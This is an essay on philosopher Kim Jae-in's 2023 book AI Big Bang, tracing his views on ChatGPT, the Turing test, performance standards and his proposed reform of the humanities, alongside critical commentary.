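# Kim Jae-in's 2023 book AI 빅뱅 (AI Big Bang) on generative AI and the humanities

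## From AlphaGo to ChatGPT: Kim's 2017 book and its 2023 successor

Kim Jae-in (김재인) is a South Korean philosopher at Kyung Hee University who writes about artificial intelligence. His book *AI 빅뱅* ("AI Big Bang") appeared in 2023, the year after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. It covers generative AI, which produces new text, images or other material after training on large collections of existing work. Kim assesses what these systems can do and argues that they make the humanities more important.

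Kim had already written one book on AI, *인공지능의 시대, 인간을 다시 묻다* ("The age of AI, asking again about the human"), in 2017. The most famous AI system in South Korea at that time was AlphaGo, which could play only Go. By 2023 it was ChatGPT, a chatbot that would answer questions on almost any topic, so the two books deal with rather different machines.

### From Deleuze to artificial intelligence

Kim works at Kyung Hee's institute for comparative culture. The slides for his November 2023 talk, *철학자가 바라본 인공지능* (2023) ("Artificial intelligence as a philosopher sees it"), list that affiliation and give his field as philosophy. He was still there in June 2026, aged 57, when he said in an interview with the newspaper 이데일리, *AI '딸깍' 너머의 힘…스스로 생각하는 사람만 살아남는다* (2026), that AI amplifies abilities people already have.

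Before Kim wrote about machines, he wrote about the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze. His article *Deleuze, Marx and Non-human Sex* (2013), in the journal *Theory & Event*, compares *Anti-Oedipus*, Deleuze's 1972 book with Félix Guattari, with Karl Marx's manuscripts of 1844. Kim finds the same ontology, or theory of what exists, in both. He first presented the paper at a conference in 2012, where Paul Patton, the English translator of Deleuze's *Difference and Repetition*, heard it and recommended it for publication. Kim has since said that the paper develops in some detail the "non-humanist ontology" that later became fashionable.

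The Seoul National University doctoral thesis *들뢰즈의 비인간주의 존재론* ("Deleuze's non-humanist ontology", 2013) explains what the phrase covers. Deleuze wanted to account for the world without appealing to God or any higher order outside it. He used "the unconscious" to mean the whole universe, which produces itself and has no parent, rather than one part of a person's mind, as psychoanalysts usually do. The thesis also stresses a practical motive, which is that people who misunderstand human nature will fail in every attempt to change the world.

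None of this is about computers, but it limits how Kim can later distinguish people from machines. A philosopher who starts from here can't easily appeal to a soul or to a special place for humans above nature, so he has to look for the difference in what people do. Kim more or less does this, and in his lectures on ChatGPT he draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's idea of the human being as a creature that overcomes itself.

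Publishers now present Kim as a philosopher of science. The bookseller Librairie Coréenne credits him with more than ten years of research on AI on its page for *Humans, don't be discouraged yet*, his short book for teenagers from October 2024. If this sales copy is right, his interest began before the Go match that made the subject famous in his country. The 144-page book has three parts, on the gaps in generative AI, what AI reveals about human beings, and what people should now study. Its publisher compares the progress of AI to a "Big Bang", the image in the title of the 2023 book.

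### AlphaGo and the public question

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol four games to one at Go in Seoul. Lee was a South Korean professional of the highest rank, 9 dan. Go, or *baduk* in Korean, has a large professional scene in South Korea, and many people had assumed that human creativity would keep the best players ahead of any computer.

One Korean study of the match, *알파고 사례 연구* (2017) ("AlphaGo case study"), treats it as a Turing test on a national scale. In the test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In the study's version, AlphaGo is the machine, Lee is the human, and the spectators are the judges. They used what they had absorbed over years of living among other people to decide which moves looked human. The study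 draws on the sociologist Harry Collins, who holds that intelligence is social and that the test really separates members of a society from outsiders. On that view, AlphaGo's playing strength mattered less than whether the spectators would accept it as one of them. The analogy is loose, since everyone knew which player was the machine, but it helps explain why a board game set people arguing about human nature.

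According to 구's *인공지능 재부팅의 은유 분석* (2023), a paper on the metaphors in Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis's book *Rebooting AI*, the match also led many young people to go into AI and the South Korean government to spend heavily on university AI departments. Enthusiasm then faded after a Tesla killed someone while driving itself and IBM's Watson, which had beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, made serious errors in diagnosing cancer.

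Professional Go players had no such pause, and the writer Jang Kang-myeong reported on what happened to them in a 2025 book. According to the bookseller Librairie Coréenne's page for the book, *The future came first*, some players gained from AI, while most either felt overwhelmed by it or had to work alongside it. Jang expects the same to happen in many other industries.

### The 2017 book: siding with Turing

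Kim's first AI book appeared the year after the AlphaGo match. In it, he sided with Turing against the American philosopher John Searle on whether a machine can think or understand. When he returned to the argument in a lecture on 2 March 2023, he could apply it to ChatGPT. He gave the lecture at KOTE, an arts venue in Seoul's Insadong district, and the website ppss.kr published the second half.

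Kim asks what it would mean for a machine to understand language. He looks up the Korean word for "understand" in an online dictionary, but entries such as "realising and knowing" only help people who already know what it means. A poll wouldn't settle the question either, because majorities can be wrong. Turing replaced the question with a game. Kim says that if a person interrogates an unseen partner for about five minutes and comes away thinking it is probably human, we have to count it as human. He stresses the word "interrogate" because Turing had in mind the kind of questioning a prosecutor does.

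Kim sets the threshold for passing the Turing test at 70 per cent confidence that the partner is human. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes, so a machine that fooled three judges in ten would fulfil his prediction. Kim's version is much harder to pass, but he still thought one could say for convenience that ChatGPT had passed, despite odd mistakes. He told the audience that most people stopped in the street in Insadong and asked how to begin studying philosophy would have no answer, while ChatGPT had one.

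Searle's objection is the Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. An American who knows only English sits in a room, and people outside pass him messages in Chinese. He looks up the characters in an English manual, copies out the reply it prescribes and passes that back. The people outside wrongly believe that someone in the room understands Chinese, when the man has only followed rules about the shapes of symbols. Philosophers describe this as having syntax without meaning. Kim agrees that ChatGPT is a gigantic Chinese room, and he says the dispute between Searle and Turing is still evenly balanced.

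He still finds Turing more realistic, for two reasons. In his example, a third of the people in the lecture hall are robots made perfectly down to the smallest detail, a third are intelligent aliens in disguise, and the rest are Koreans, all chatting in Korean. Nobody could tell them apart. Talking to them is the only test available, and by that test all of them understand.

The other reason concerns what we can know about other minds. We are each sure that we think because we are aware of doing it, but we have only outside evidence about anyone else. Kim gives the example of the director of the festival where he was speaking, who might be an alien. Opening the skull would not help, Kim says, because what looks like a brain might be part of the disguise.

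Kim's argument shows that a judge outside the room has nothing better than conversation to go on, but not that whatever passes the test understands. Searle built his example to be a case where the judges outside get it wrong. Kim can reply that the same doubt then extends to every other human being, but a follower of Searle need not accept that. Other people have bodies like mine and learned to speak roughly as I did. That gives me a reason to think they understand, and I have no such reason in the case of a manual. The disguised robots remove that reason only because Kim has stipulated a perfect disguise. ChatGPT has no disguise, and its makers know how they trained it. So the argument works better as a practical rule for dealing with machines than as a theory of understanding.

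Kim seems to feel this himself. Later in the same lecture he moves from whether ChatGPT passes to what human thinking is for, and his answer is much less favourable to ChatGPT.

### ChatGPT and *AI 빅뱅*

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and frightened people in a way AlphaGo had not. *챗GPT에서 시작된 AI와의 전면적 대면*, a Seoul National University Asia Center briefing from May 2023, attributes the difference to how directly each program affected people. Those who didn't play Go could regard AlphaGo as somebody else's problem, but ChatGPT could directly affect teaching and research, which was the briefing writers' own work.

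They add that nobody should have been surprised, since machine translation was already in wide use. Kim made a similar point in his November 2023 talk, where about a dozen of his thirty slides covered image generators. His history begins in January 2021 with OpenAI's DALL-E, which could draw an avocado-shaped armchair from a written request. In August 2022 Jason Allen won the digital art category at the Colorado State Fair with *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, which he had made with the image generator Midjourney. Programs that turned text into video and into three-dimensional models followed in October. All of this came before ChatGPT, and Kim remarks on his slide that generative AI had already begun without people noticing.

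Kim's March 2023 lecture suggests why he returned to the subject after six years. He said that ChatGPT and translation programs such as DeepL keep forcing people to ask what a human being is and what it means for a human being to think. This theme also fits the second half of his 2017 book's title, "asking again about the human".

Kim was also annoyed with his colleagues. ChatGPT had arrived just before the winter vacation, and by the start of term in March South Korean professors were arguing over whether to ban it. Some wanted exams without internet access or essays written in the classroom, while others would let students use it if they disclosed it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had described ChatGPT in January as "high-tech plagiarism", and Kim thought the Korean debate never moved past that concern. He found it pathetic that universities worried first about cheating and hardly at all about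 what essay writing is supposed to teach students to do.

### How a language model produces an answer

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. The Korea University computer scientist 임 (2026), in *AI should be Handmaid of Human and Business*, illustrates the task with an unfinished Korean sentence, "나는 어제 밥을 …" (literally "I yesterday rice …"). Korean puts the verb last, so the next word might be "ate" or "bought". The network is in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers, and it uses the words so far to calculate a probability for every possible continuation. During training, a computer compares those probabilities with the word that actually came next in the source text, then adjusts the numbers slightly to make that word more probable. It repeats this step across an enormous quantity of writing. People write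 about eating rice more often than about buying it, so the network learns to give "ate" a higher probability than "bought", though an earlier mention of a shop can reverse this. To predict well over so much text, the network has to learn grammar and many facts.

A network with only this training continues a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. Peters (2023), in *AI and the Future of Humanity*, lists two methods behind ChatGPT. Supervised learning trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answer that people rate highly. Developers have since added reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the first piece of the answer, and the software adds one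 of the likelier candidates to the text. This repeats until the answer is complete. The software does not look up whether a sentence is true unless developers connect the model to a search engine or another tool. The Asia Business Daily's *The Quest New Release 'The Generative AI Revolution'*, a Korean article from April 2023, attributed ChatGPT's odder answers to a lack of training text on some subjects, and its especially high error rate in Korean to a shortage of Korean training data.

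## What Kim says generative AI can and cannot do

Kim acknowledges that generative AI can do a lot. In his November 2023 talk he said that it was now competing in "generation" and "creation", so people would have to rethink what makes them distinctive. He also wanted his audience to consider systems other than ChatGPT, such as the translator DeepL and Clova Note, a service from the Korean company Naver that turns recorded speech into text. He expected such systems to have a powerful influence.

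Kim adapts Plato's comparison of the soul to a chariot whose driver has to control the horses. He compares today's technology to a car with an accelerator but no brake or steering wheel, and says philosophy must supply them. This is close to his main claim about AI, that the machine can provide the power but someone else has to choose the direction.

### A cat above the Sea of Fog

One example in Kim's slides is an image made with Stable Diffusion from the prompt "Caspar David Friedrich, a cat above the Sea of Fog". Stability AI released the image generator in August 2022, and because it was open source, outside developers were adding features and plugging it into other programs within a week. Without stating a conclusion, Kim shows the image again next to Friedrich's *Wanderer above the Sea of Fog*, painted around 1817, in which a man in a dark coat stands on a rock with his back to us and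 looks out over mountains half hidden by mist.

Stable Diffusion learned from a huge number of captioned pictures. During training, software added random noise to the pictures and the network learned to remove it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and gradually removes it, guided by the words of the request. It has learned what usually goes with the word "cat" and with Friedrich's name, and it produces an image that fits both rather than pasting together parts of stored pictures.

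The image is new in that the program did not copy it from a file. But whoever typed the request had already made the joke by taking a famous title and replacing the man with a cat, and the composition was Friedrich's. The program added the execution, which would have taken a painter days.

Recombination alone may not distinguish the machine from the artist. In *The Mimesis of Difference*, Mácha describes generative AI roughly as repeating selected elements of its training data and rearranging them. But he takes the idea of repetition from Deleuze, who thought that repeating something could produce a difference. Kim wrote his doctoral thesis on Deleuze, so he can't easily dismiss repetition as mere copying. Artists also recombine things that already exist, as Friedrich did with fog and overcoats. If recombination is to count against the machine, Kim has to explain when a combination amounts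 to something more, which he had tried to do eight months earlier.

### Summaries, errors and the average

In the March 2023 lecture that ppss.kr published, Kim discussed ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. When he gave it a newspaper article of about 5,000 words, it returned a ten-line summary that named the article's topics but included little of its content. He complained that ChatGPT would reduce an hour of his own lecture to a note that the speaker had said interesting things about ChatGPT and DeepL. He recommended using such summaries like the abstract of a journal article, to decide whether the full text is worth reading. That was fair advice in early 2023, but it was based on one early product and doesn't establish a permanent limit.

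Kim noticed that people often called ChatGPT an idiot in their own field and marvelled at it in fields they didn't know. He knows that Socrates left no writings, for example, so he can catch a mistake on that point that a newcomer to philosophy would miss. He explains that ChatGPT handles average knowledge but fails on what he calls anomalies, the rare and exceptional things that people learn only through long study.

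Kim pictures human knowledge as a region whose crowded centre holds whatever people have said and done most often. He calls this centre stagnant water. Someone who moves away from it may simply be eccentric, or may have leapt to something that did not exist before, and Kim counts only the leap as creative. He then suggests that "thinking" and "understanding" really mean going beyond what one has inherited and bringing something back to the common store, as people do in science, art and philosophy. Here he relies on Nietzsche's idea of self-overcoming.

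By this measure the cat is only a mild eccentricity. But the measure fits badly with what Kim said earlier in the same lecture, when he followed Turing and allowed that ChatGPT understands if it can carry on a conversation. Most human conversation stays in the stagnant water. If thinking means going beyond the inheritance, then the passers-by in Insadong who couldn't say how to begin studying philosophy were not thinking, and neither is anyone who asks the way to the station. Kim could reply that he means humanity at its best, but he would then have to compare that with the best AI can do, rather than with a routine answer from ChatGPT.

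"Average" is also technically imprecise, because a language model learns probabilities for rare continuations as well as common ones, and an unusual request can lead it to produce text that is far from typical. Training on problems with checkable answers makes its output depend even less on what is common, because it rewards a method that works even if hardly anyone has used it before. Kim was describing a real weakness of ChatGPT in March 2023, but he gave no reason why every later system must share it.

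Part of the difficulty is that people mean different things by creativity. Franceschelli and Musolesi, in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, separate a functionalist view, which looks at the observable features of what a system produces, from an ontological one, which is about what the system is. Kim's claim about the average is functionalist, and better output could refute it. Brainard, in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation*, accepts that current AI may produce new and valuable things, but argues that it lacks agency and curiosity, a motivation to seek knowledge and similar goods. Better output could not refute this position, and Kim's November argument is of the same kind.

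### The performance standard

In his slides, Kim asks whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has begun. AGI is usually understood as a machine with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He answers that philosophy, psychology and education must first redefine general intelligence together. After three slides on possible early signs of AGI, he concludes that a tool is only a tool, not a subject. By "subject" he seems to mean something that acts for purposes of its own.

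He then turns to the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google. He uses the third edition, from 2010, which has a diagram of a learning agent on page 55. In the textbook, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. One part of the learning agent chooses actions, and another improves those choices. A "critic" compares the results with a performance standard, which defines good and bad results, and passes its assessment to the part that improves the choices.

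The agent needs the critic because information about the world doesn't come marked as good or bad. A chess program can detect that its opponent's king has no escape, but something in the program must also treat this as winning, and winning as desirable. Kim quotes Russell and Norvig (p. 830), who say that without feedback on what is good and bad, an agent has no grounds for choosing its next move. Because this feedback arrives as one more input, the agent must be "hardwired" to recognise it as a reward. Kim clarifies in square brackets that the criterion of judgement is what has to be wired in.

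His heading for these slides calls the performance standard a limit of AI architecture. He does not write out how this leads to the verdict about tools, but the argument seems to run as follows:

1. An agent can learn to act well only if it receives feedback about good and bad.
2. It can use that feedback only if its design already makes it treat certain inputs as rewards.
3. Its standard of good and bad therefore comes from whoever designed it.
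4. Something whose standard comes from outside is a tool and not a subject.

A language model trained on human ratings fits the first three steps quite well. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second network that predicts how highly people would rate a new answer. The language model then produces answers, the second network scores them, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The model controls neither the ratings nor the training. If the raters prefer confident answers, the model will sound confident whether or not it is right.

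The diagram fits less well after training. The released model gets no score when it answers a question. It uses the numbers that training left in the network, and the raters' preferences have become part of how it works. Its standard came from outside but is no longer outside in the way the diagram suggests. Kim's argument therefore depends mainly on the fourth step, which says that the origin of a standard determines what kind of thing the agent is.

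### Pain, food and where standards come from

Kim's own quotation is a problem for his argument. According to the last sentence he quotes from page 830, animals too seem to be hardwired to recognise pain and hunger as negative rewards and pleasure and eating as positive ones. Humans are animals, and no one chooses to find a burn unpleasant or decides as a baby that milk is good, so if a standard from outside makes something a tool, people are tools as well.

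Kim could say that evolution has no purposes, whereas the makers of an AI system do, and that a tool is something made for somebody's purpose. This is a better criterion than external origin, but I doubt it is good enough. Shepherds wanted sheep herded, so breeders produced sheepdogs that love herding. A sheepdog is useful to the shepherd, but it also plainly wants things for itself. Knowing why someone gave a creature its desires does not tell us whether it now has desires of its own.

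Kim needs to show that a machine with changeable standards is impossible, and the textbook's reason for keeping the standard outside the agent doesn't show this either. Engineers sensibly keep the standard out of the agent's reach because an agent that could rewrite it could give itself top marks for anything it did, which would defeat the purpose of training.

Kim's March lecture raises a further problem for his November talk. In March he argued that opening someone's skull would not reveal whether they think, because we can judge other minds only by talking to them. In November he looks at a diagram of the machine's insides, which is much like opening the skull, and concludes that there is no subject there. If conversation is the only test of understanding, he needs to explain why a diagram can be the test of being a subject. He might answer that understanding and having purposes are different,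 so ChatGPT can have the one without the other. That would make the two talks consistent, but he would still need to explain why he uses different kinds of evidence for each.

The most promising way to repair the argument is to say that people can revise the standards they start with. A hunger striker still feels hunger as bad but refuses food anyway. People convert to religions, or come to despise the career they once wanted. A machine that only pursued the reward its designers chose would differ from people in an important way.

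The claim that humans revise their standards would fit everything Kim says in 2023, but he doesn't use it to support his argument about tools. He comes near it in the lecture on ppss.kr when he discusses Nietzsche's self-overcoming, but there he is talking about adding new things to what humanity has inherited. An artist can add a new painting without changing their idea of a good painting, though great artists have often had to do both. Kim also quotes a colleague, Min Kyung-jin, who compares AI to an architect and says we need an inspector to check whether the building is sound. Kim wants people to be good at this sort of judgement, but that doesn't settle whether they can also change the standards they judge by.

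Even with this addition, the argument would be incomplete. The hunger striker puts justice above food, and presumably learned to care about justice from parents, teachers or books. People use some of their standards to revise others, and the standards they use also came from somewhere. The ability to revise would then separate people from machines, and only observation, not a diagram from 2010, can show whether a given machine has that ability.

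Kim also blurs his own distinction between the tool and its user. He ended the March lecture with Winston Churchill's remark that people shape their buildings and the buildings then shape them, and he said that humans and technology evolve together. If so, AI partly shapes the standards people use to judge it. Someone who reads machine-written prose all day may come to consider it good writing, and may then be asked to rate the next model.

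None of this bears directly on whether AGI will arrive. A machine could match people at every cognitive task while working entirely to standards set by others. Kim would call it a tool, but it would also be AGI on the usual definition. He can avoid that result if his redefinition of general intelligence requires having one's own standards, but then he rules out AGI by definition.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, which took place before Kim's first AI book, provides a counterexample to his claim about the average. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that hardly any professional would have considered, and expert commentators at first suspected a mistake. AlphaGo won the game, and Go players came to admire the move. The program had learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself, so it could find good moves that people rarely or never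 made.

In Kim's terms, this looks like a leap out of the stagnant water. It also reverses his observation about experts, because the people who knew Go best were the ones impressed. AlphaGo was not a language model, and Go has a clear winner, which makes self-improvement much easier than it would be in philosophy. But Franceschelli and Musolesi say that language models have also reached human and even superhuman performance in several domains, particularly as part of systems that can act. They add that it is still disputed whether this makes the models creative. Since a model can perform well without being original, their remark weakens but does not refute Kim's picture of a machine stuck at the average.

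Move 37 does not refute Kim's argument about standards, because AlphaGo did not decide what counts as winning at Go. Lee didn't decide that either, though, and Go players can be creative under rules they inherited. So a system can overcome the first of Kim's two limits on AI without overcoming the second. It can be original in the sense of his March lecture and still be a tool in the sense of his November one.

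The second is harder to test. Chatbots sometimes refuse a request and give an ethical reason. A defender of Kim would say that the model absorbed its standards from a great deal of human writing about right and wrong, and that further training shaped how it applied what it learned. On this view, people built the refusal into the product, like the switch that turns a kettle off when the water boils.

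On the other reading, the standards have become closer to the model's own. The user wants the job done, but the model puts something else first, and we don't normally expect a tool to have reservations about its job. The defender is probably right that these reservations come from training. But a human employee who refuses work he thinks wrong also got his conscience from somewhere, and we call it his. To decide whether the model's standards are its own in that sense, we would want to know whether it applies them consistently across different cases and can change them in response to a good argument. Their origin in training doesn't answer either question.

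### What Kim has kept since 2017

Kim still sides with Turing over Searle. In 2017 this was mostly a view about machines that did not exist yet, but by 2023 it committed him to saying that a program anyone could use at home understood language, at least for practical purposes. In both of his talks that year, he distinguishes humans from AI on other grounds. In March he says that humans go beyond what they inherit, and in November that they are subjects.

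Kim's view does not seem to have changed much since then. His 2024 book for teenagers still has a part on the gaps in generative AI. His June 2026 remark that AI amplifies abilities people already have restates the tool view in friendlier words, since AI would still need a person whose abilities it could amplify. The remark also improves on the claim about averages, because it sets no limit on how powerful AI can be.

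## Why Kim expects the humanities to matter more, and how readers responded

If AI amplifies people's existing abilities, much depends on what those abilities are. Kim expects the humanities to matter more because he thinks they can teach people to judge what is worth doing, provided that universities and schools reform them thoroughly. He outlined the reform in his November 2023 talk at the Global HR Forum in Seoul, and aimed part of the talk at employers. Its subtitle presents the "expanded humanities" (확장된 인문학) as the alternative.

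### The driver and the horses

Kim's car without a brake or steering wheel is based on Plato's chariot. In the *Phaedrus*, Plato compares the soul to a driver with two winged horses, one noble and obedient, the other prone to bolting after what it wants. The horses supply the movement, and the driver, usually interpreted as reason, has to guide them both the right way. In Kim's version, technology replaces the horses, and philosophy has to control its speed and direction.

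Whoever controls speed and direction has to decide which destinations are worth reaching and which risks are worth taking. Kim assigns these value judgements to the humanities. Their core, as he describes it, is to offer meaning, values and a vision for life, and also fun and play. Including fun and play means that he doesn't want the humanities only to slow things down.

Plato's image of a driver and horses suits a soul better than an industry. The driver and horses are parts of one person, so when reason prevails the whole person turns. But companies build AI, and a philosophy professor who has worked out where it ought to go, the driver in Kim's version, has no control over them. Kim says the humanities should catch up with science, technology, politics and diplomacy, take the lead on the economy and welfare, and make history. He seems to offer only education as a way to achieve this.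 If everyone studies the humanities, the people who build and regulate AI will have studied them too.

### Breaking up *munsacheol*

Koreans often call the humanities *munsacheol* (문사철), which combines one syllable each from the words for literature, history and philosophy. Kim wants to break up this grouping and replace a humanities of texts with a humanities of reality. He sees no reason to be attached to the grouping, because its history is short. According to Kim, Nishi Amane, a scholar in Meiji Japan (1868–1912), coined the words for both "literature" and "philosophy".

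He is right about philosophy. Nishi invented *tetsugaku* (哲学), which Koreans pronounce *cheolhak*, to translate the European word. But the word for literature, *munhak* (文學), is more than two thousand years old. In the *Analects* of Confucius it means something like learning. Japanese writers of the Meiji period gave it its modern sense of poems, plays and novels.

The etymology wouldn't prove much even if Kim had it entirely right, because a practice can be much older than its name. Koreans wrote poetry, history and commentaries on Confucian classics long before universities sorted these into departments. Kim's better reason for breaking up the group is that it leaves out mathematics and science. South Korean schools have traditionally divided pupils into a humanities track and a science track. Kim calls this "subtractive" education because it defines humanities pupils by the mathematics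 and science they don't have to learn. They can finish school able to read Kant but unable to follow an explanation of how a language model works.

In its place, Kim proposes "new liberal arts", modelled on the seven subjects of the medieval European university. Students began with the trivium of grammar, logic and rhetoric, then studied the quadrivium of arithmetic, geometry, music and astronomy. The quadrivium was largely mathematical, since even music meant the theory of ratios between notes. Arts students were therefore not expected to give up mathematics to concentrate on the humanities.

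Kim wants to revive the spirit of this curriculum rather than its syllabus. He makes criticism its central practice and *sapere aude* ("dare to know") its motto, a phrase from the Roman poet Horace that Kant later used to sum up the Enlightenment. A modern university could teach the medieval range of subjects in Kant's spirit, though the combination is slightly odd, because Kant urged people to think for themselves and medieval students spent much of their time explaining authoritative texts.

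### Expanded literacy

Literacy is the skill Kim wants everyone to have. The humanities used to develop it by teaching people to read and write well in natural languages such as Korean. Kim thinks people now also need to read mathematics, natural science, technology, art and digital media, all of which he treats as languages. He calls the ability to use them expanded literacy.

Kim expects two practical benefits. As some jobs disappear and others appear, many people will be between jobs and have to retrain, which is much easier for someone who can already read a graph or a few lines of code. Kim calls learning how to learn a "meta-skill". The other benefit is cooperation. If a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first, doctors, programmers and lawyers have to work on it together. Each has to understand the others' concerns without needing their expertise.

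The word "literacy" makes this sound easier than it is, because anyone who can read Korean can read a Korean newspaper, but reading a physics paper requires knowing a good deal of physics. Kim must therefore mean something closer to knowing what a physicist's claim is based on than to being able to check it.

Kim's slides include no sample lesson, but Lee Kang-jae, a professor of Chinese literature at Seoul National University, was already teaching something similar. Lee described his classes in the university's Asia Center briefing of May 2023. In a course on the *Mencius*, a Confucian classic, he and his students spent part of the first meeting discussing five AI translators' versions of passages from the book. For the exam, he planned to give students a passage of classical Chinese with a machine translation and ask which parts of the translation were wrong and why.

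One of Lee's examples shows what a good answer would require. In an ancient text, the word 大夫 refers to a member of the nobility, but a program translated it as "doctor", its modern meaning. A student needs some ancient history to spot the mistake. Explaining it also requires knowing that these programs learn from examples and that most of their Chinese examples are modern. This takes very little statistics, but a student who had learned none could say only that the program made a mistake.

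Lee said it was only a matter of time before the programs stopped making such mistakes. His exam question would then no longer work, but there would still be plenty to teach. He mentions a phrase from the *Mencius*, which the programs also mistranslated, about high and low competing with each other for profit. Mencius thought this put a state in danger. Students could learn what he thought from a perfect translation, but they would still have to decide whether he was right. Kim's case for the humanities depends on questions like whether Mencius was right, because they remain even when the software improves.

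Lee puts more weight on specialist knowledge than Kim does. He says people have to be smarter than ChatGPT to use it as a tool, and should use it in fields they know well. When he asked it about women who had studied the Confucian classics in Joseon Korea, it made up names and explained why these people were important. Lee knew the field well enough to object, and ChatGPT apologised. Kim had said much the same in his March lecture, arguing that people learn about rare and exceptional things only through long study. That argument supports depth, whereas expanded literacy offers breadth. Kim can reply that students should start with breadth and then specialise, but their time is limited, and learning programming leaves less of it for studying Mencius.

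### Kim Gi-bong and Kim Dae-sik

In Kim Jae-in's account, humans remain in control of AI. Kim Gi-bong (2023), in *생성형 AI 시대 인문학 선언* ("Humanities manifesto in the age of generative AI"), expects them to share control with it. He describes modern civilisation as one in which people make books and books make people. The printing press did not change this, because it only copied what human authors had written. ChatGPT "steals" from many authors and composes its own sentences, so Kim Gi-bong thinks it could reset how human culture accumulates. He predicts that humans will lose the leading role in civilisation and that its future will depend on how well people and machines work together. He calls for a "post-human humanities" to consider what a human being would then be.

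One might have expected this from Kim Jae-in, who wrote his thesis on a "non-humanist ontology" and ended his March lecture by saying that humans and technology evolve together. Both men think that tools change their makers, but they disagree about whether the makers stay in control. Kim Jae-in's position on that question relies on his view that AI is a tool and not a subject. If that view is wrong, Kim Gi-bong's programme seems more natural for a follower of Deleuze.

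Kim Dae-sik, a professor of electrical engineering at the Korean science university KAIST who had published a book of his conversations with ChatGPT about love, justice, death and gods, gave more practical advice. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Writer ChatGPT Emerges*, he told a press conference in February 2023 that ChatGPT would not eliminate writers or professors, but that those who used it well might eliminate those who didn't. He said the key was how to ask questions. At first ChatGPT had answered him blandly, saying that the future could be a utopia or a dystopia. When he told it to assume that it was an AI from the 31st century, it replied that humanity had lost its autonomy and freedom.

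Kim Jae-in also values good questions, and lists the ability to ask them among the things companies want from the humanities. But Kim Dae-sik's example is about getting a more interesting answer from a particular program, and the 31st-century answer is no more likely to be true than the first one. Kim Jae-in cares more about the next step, when someone has to decide whether to believe the answer and what to do about it.

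Kim Dae-sik was also much less confident that people would stay in control than his advice suggests. In April, he opened *챗GPT에게 묻는 한국의 미래* ("Korea's future, as asked of ChatGPT"; Kim Dae-sik, 2023) with a page about the country's opportunities and risks, then revealed that ChatGPT had written it. He pointed out that language models had gained unexpected abilities as they grew larger, and wondered what a model a million times larger could do. He wrote that generative AI might already be turning into AGI, and that it no longer seemed impossible that something other than *Homo sapiens* would come to own the Earth. In that case, skill at asking questions would help a person compete with other people for a while, but it would not keep humans in charge.

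### Whether the humanities teach judgement

Even if Kim Jae-in is right that AI needs people who can judge values, studying the humanities may not produce them. A nurse who has spent twenty years with dying patients may know better than a specialist in Hegel what a hospital should let its AI decide. Martin Heidegger, one of the most learned philosophers of the twentieth century, joined the Nazi Party in 1933. Kim tells his audience that industry wants critical thinking, creativity, persuasion and an understanding of people. This may well be true, but philosophy departments aren't necessarily the place to learn critical thinking.

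Kim's best reply is that he isn't defending those departments. He defines the humanities as the work of continually evaluating the values people live by and supplying ideas for dealing with reality. He says they are useful for living before they are useful for the economy, and he wants them for everyone, including the nurse. People make value judgements even if they have never practised arguing about values. An engineer who decides what a model gets rewarded for is making a value judgement, and without that practice may not notice that there was a choice. Training in the humanities doesn't guarantee good judgement, but it can still help, just as medical school helps people become good doctors without guaranteeing that they will.

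This reply makes the claim more plausible but less interesting. If the humanities include mathematics, science, technology and any careful thought about values, then saying that they will matter more is close to saying that education will matter more. Kim also offers no evidence that students who take such a course judge better afterwards than similar students who don't. Such evidence would strengthen his case, and doctors have it for much of what they learn.

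Universities might also adopt his vocabulary without the substance. Kim Hye-na (2017), in *대학의 융합 시나리오와 그 딜레마* ("The university's convergence scenarios and their dilemmas"), argued that universities in an identity crisis were using "convergence", the Korean term for work across disciplines, to justify themselves. Words such as "flexibility" and "innovation" could win over people of every political view because they referred to nothing. She thought that those who wanted knowledge to make money were winning the argument, while those who hoped to restore the wholeness of knowledge were merely nostalgic. Kim Jae-in appeals to both groups with his medieval curriculum and his list of skills for employers. But his demand that humanities students learn mathematics is specific, and a university can't meet it by renaming a course.

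### The humanities in 2026

*AI 빅뱅* seems to have drawn little published response. A limited search in December 2026 found no reviews, prizes, sales figures or academic citations. There is more evidence on whether the humanities have revived as Kim hoped.

Philosophy, at least, was popular in South Korea in the autumn of 2026. In October, reporters from the news agency Newsis visited a large Seoul bookshop and found Seneca and Schopenhauer on the overall bestseller stand (*AI 시대에 철학이 뜬다?*, "Is philosophy on the rise in the AI era?", 2026). A 24-year-old job-seeker had used AI to polish interview answers, then realised they couldn't find out from it what sort of life to want. A 26-year-old office worker said that telling ChatGPT about problems felt somehow empty.

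Newsis also reported a rush to study philosophy. Across 15 major universities, philosophy departments received more than 100 applications for each place awarded by essay exam. The ratio was 78 to 1 at Yonsei and 270 to 1 at Hanyang, where it had risen 37.5 per cent in a year. These figures count applications, not students, and Korean applicants can try several universities in the same round. Ratios are high for essay exams in many subjects because the exams cover few places. More applications also do not increase the number of students a department admits, since its places are fixed.

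Other reports were less encouraging. The Asia Business Daily reported in March 2025 that applications to humanities departments were steadily falling as companies and universities chased AI and coding skills. The following month, the newspaper's column *AI Skills Alone Are Not Enough* noted that the great future many people had predicted for humanistic literacy had not arrived. Young Koreans were still joking "munsonghamnida", roughly "sorry for studying the humanities". These reports and the one from Newsis could all be right, since philosophy might be doing well while the humanities as a whole shrink, or the mood might have changed in eighteen months. But a revival in bookshops and in one subject's entrance exams is much smaller than the one Kim wants.

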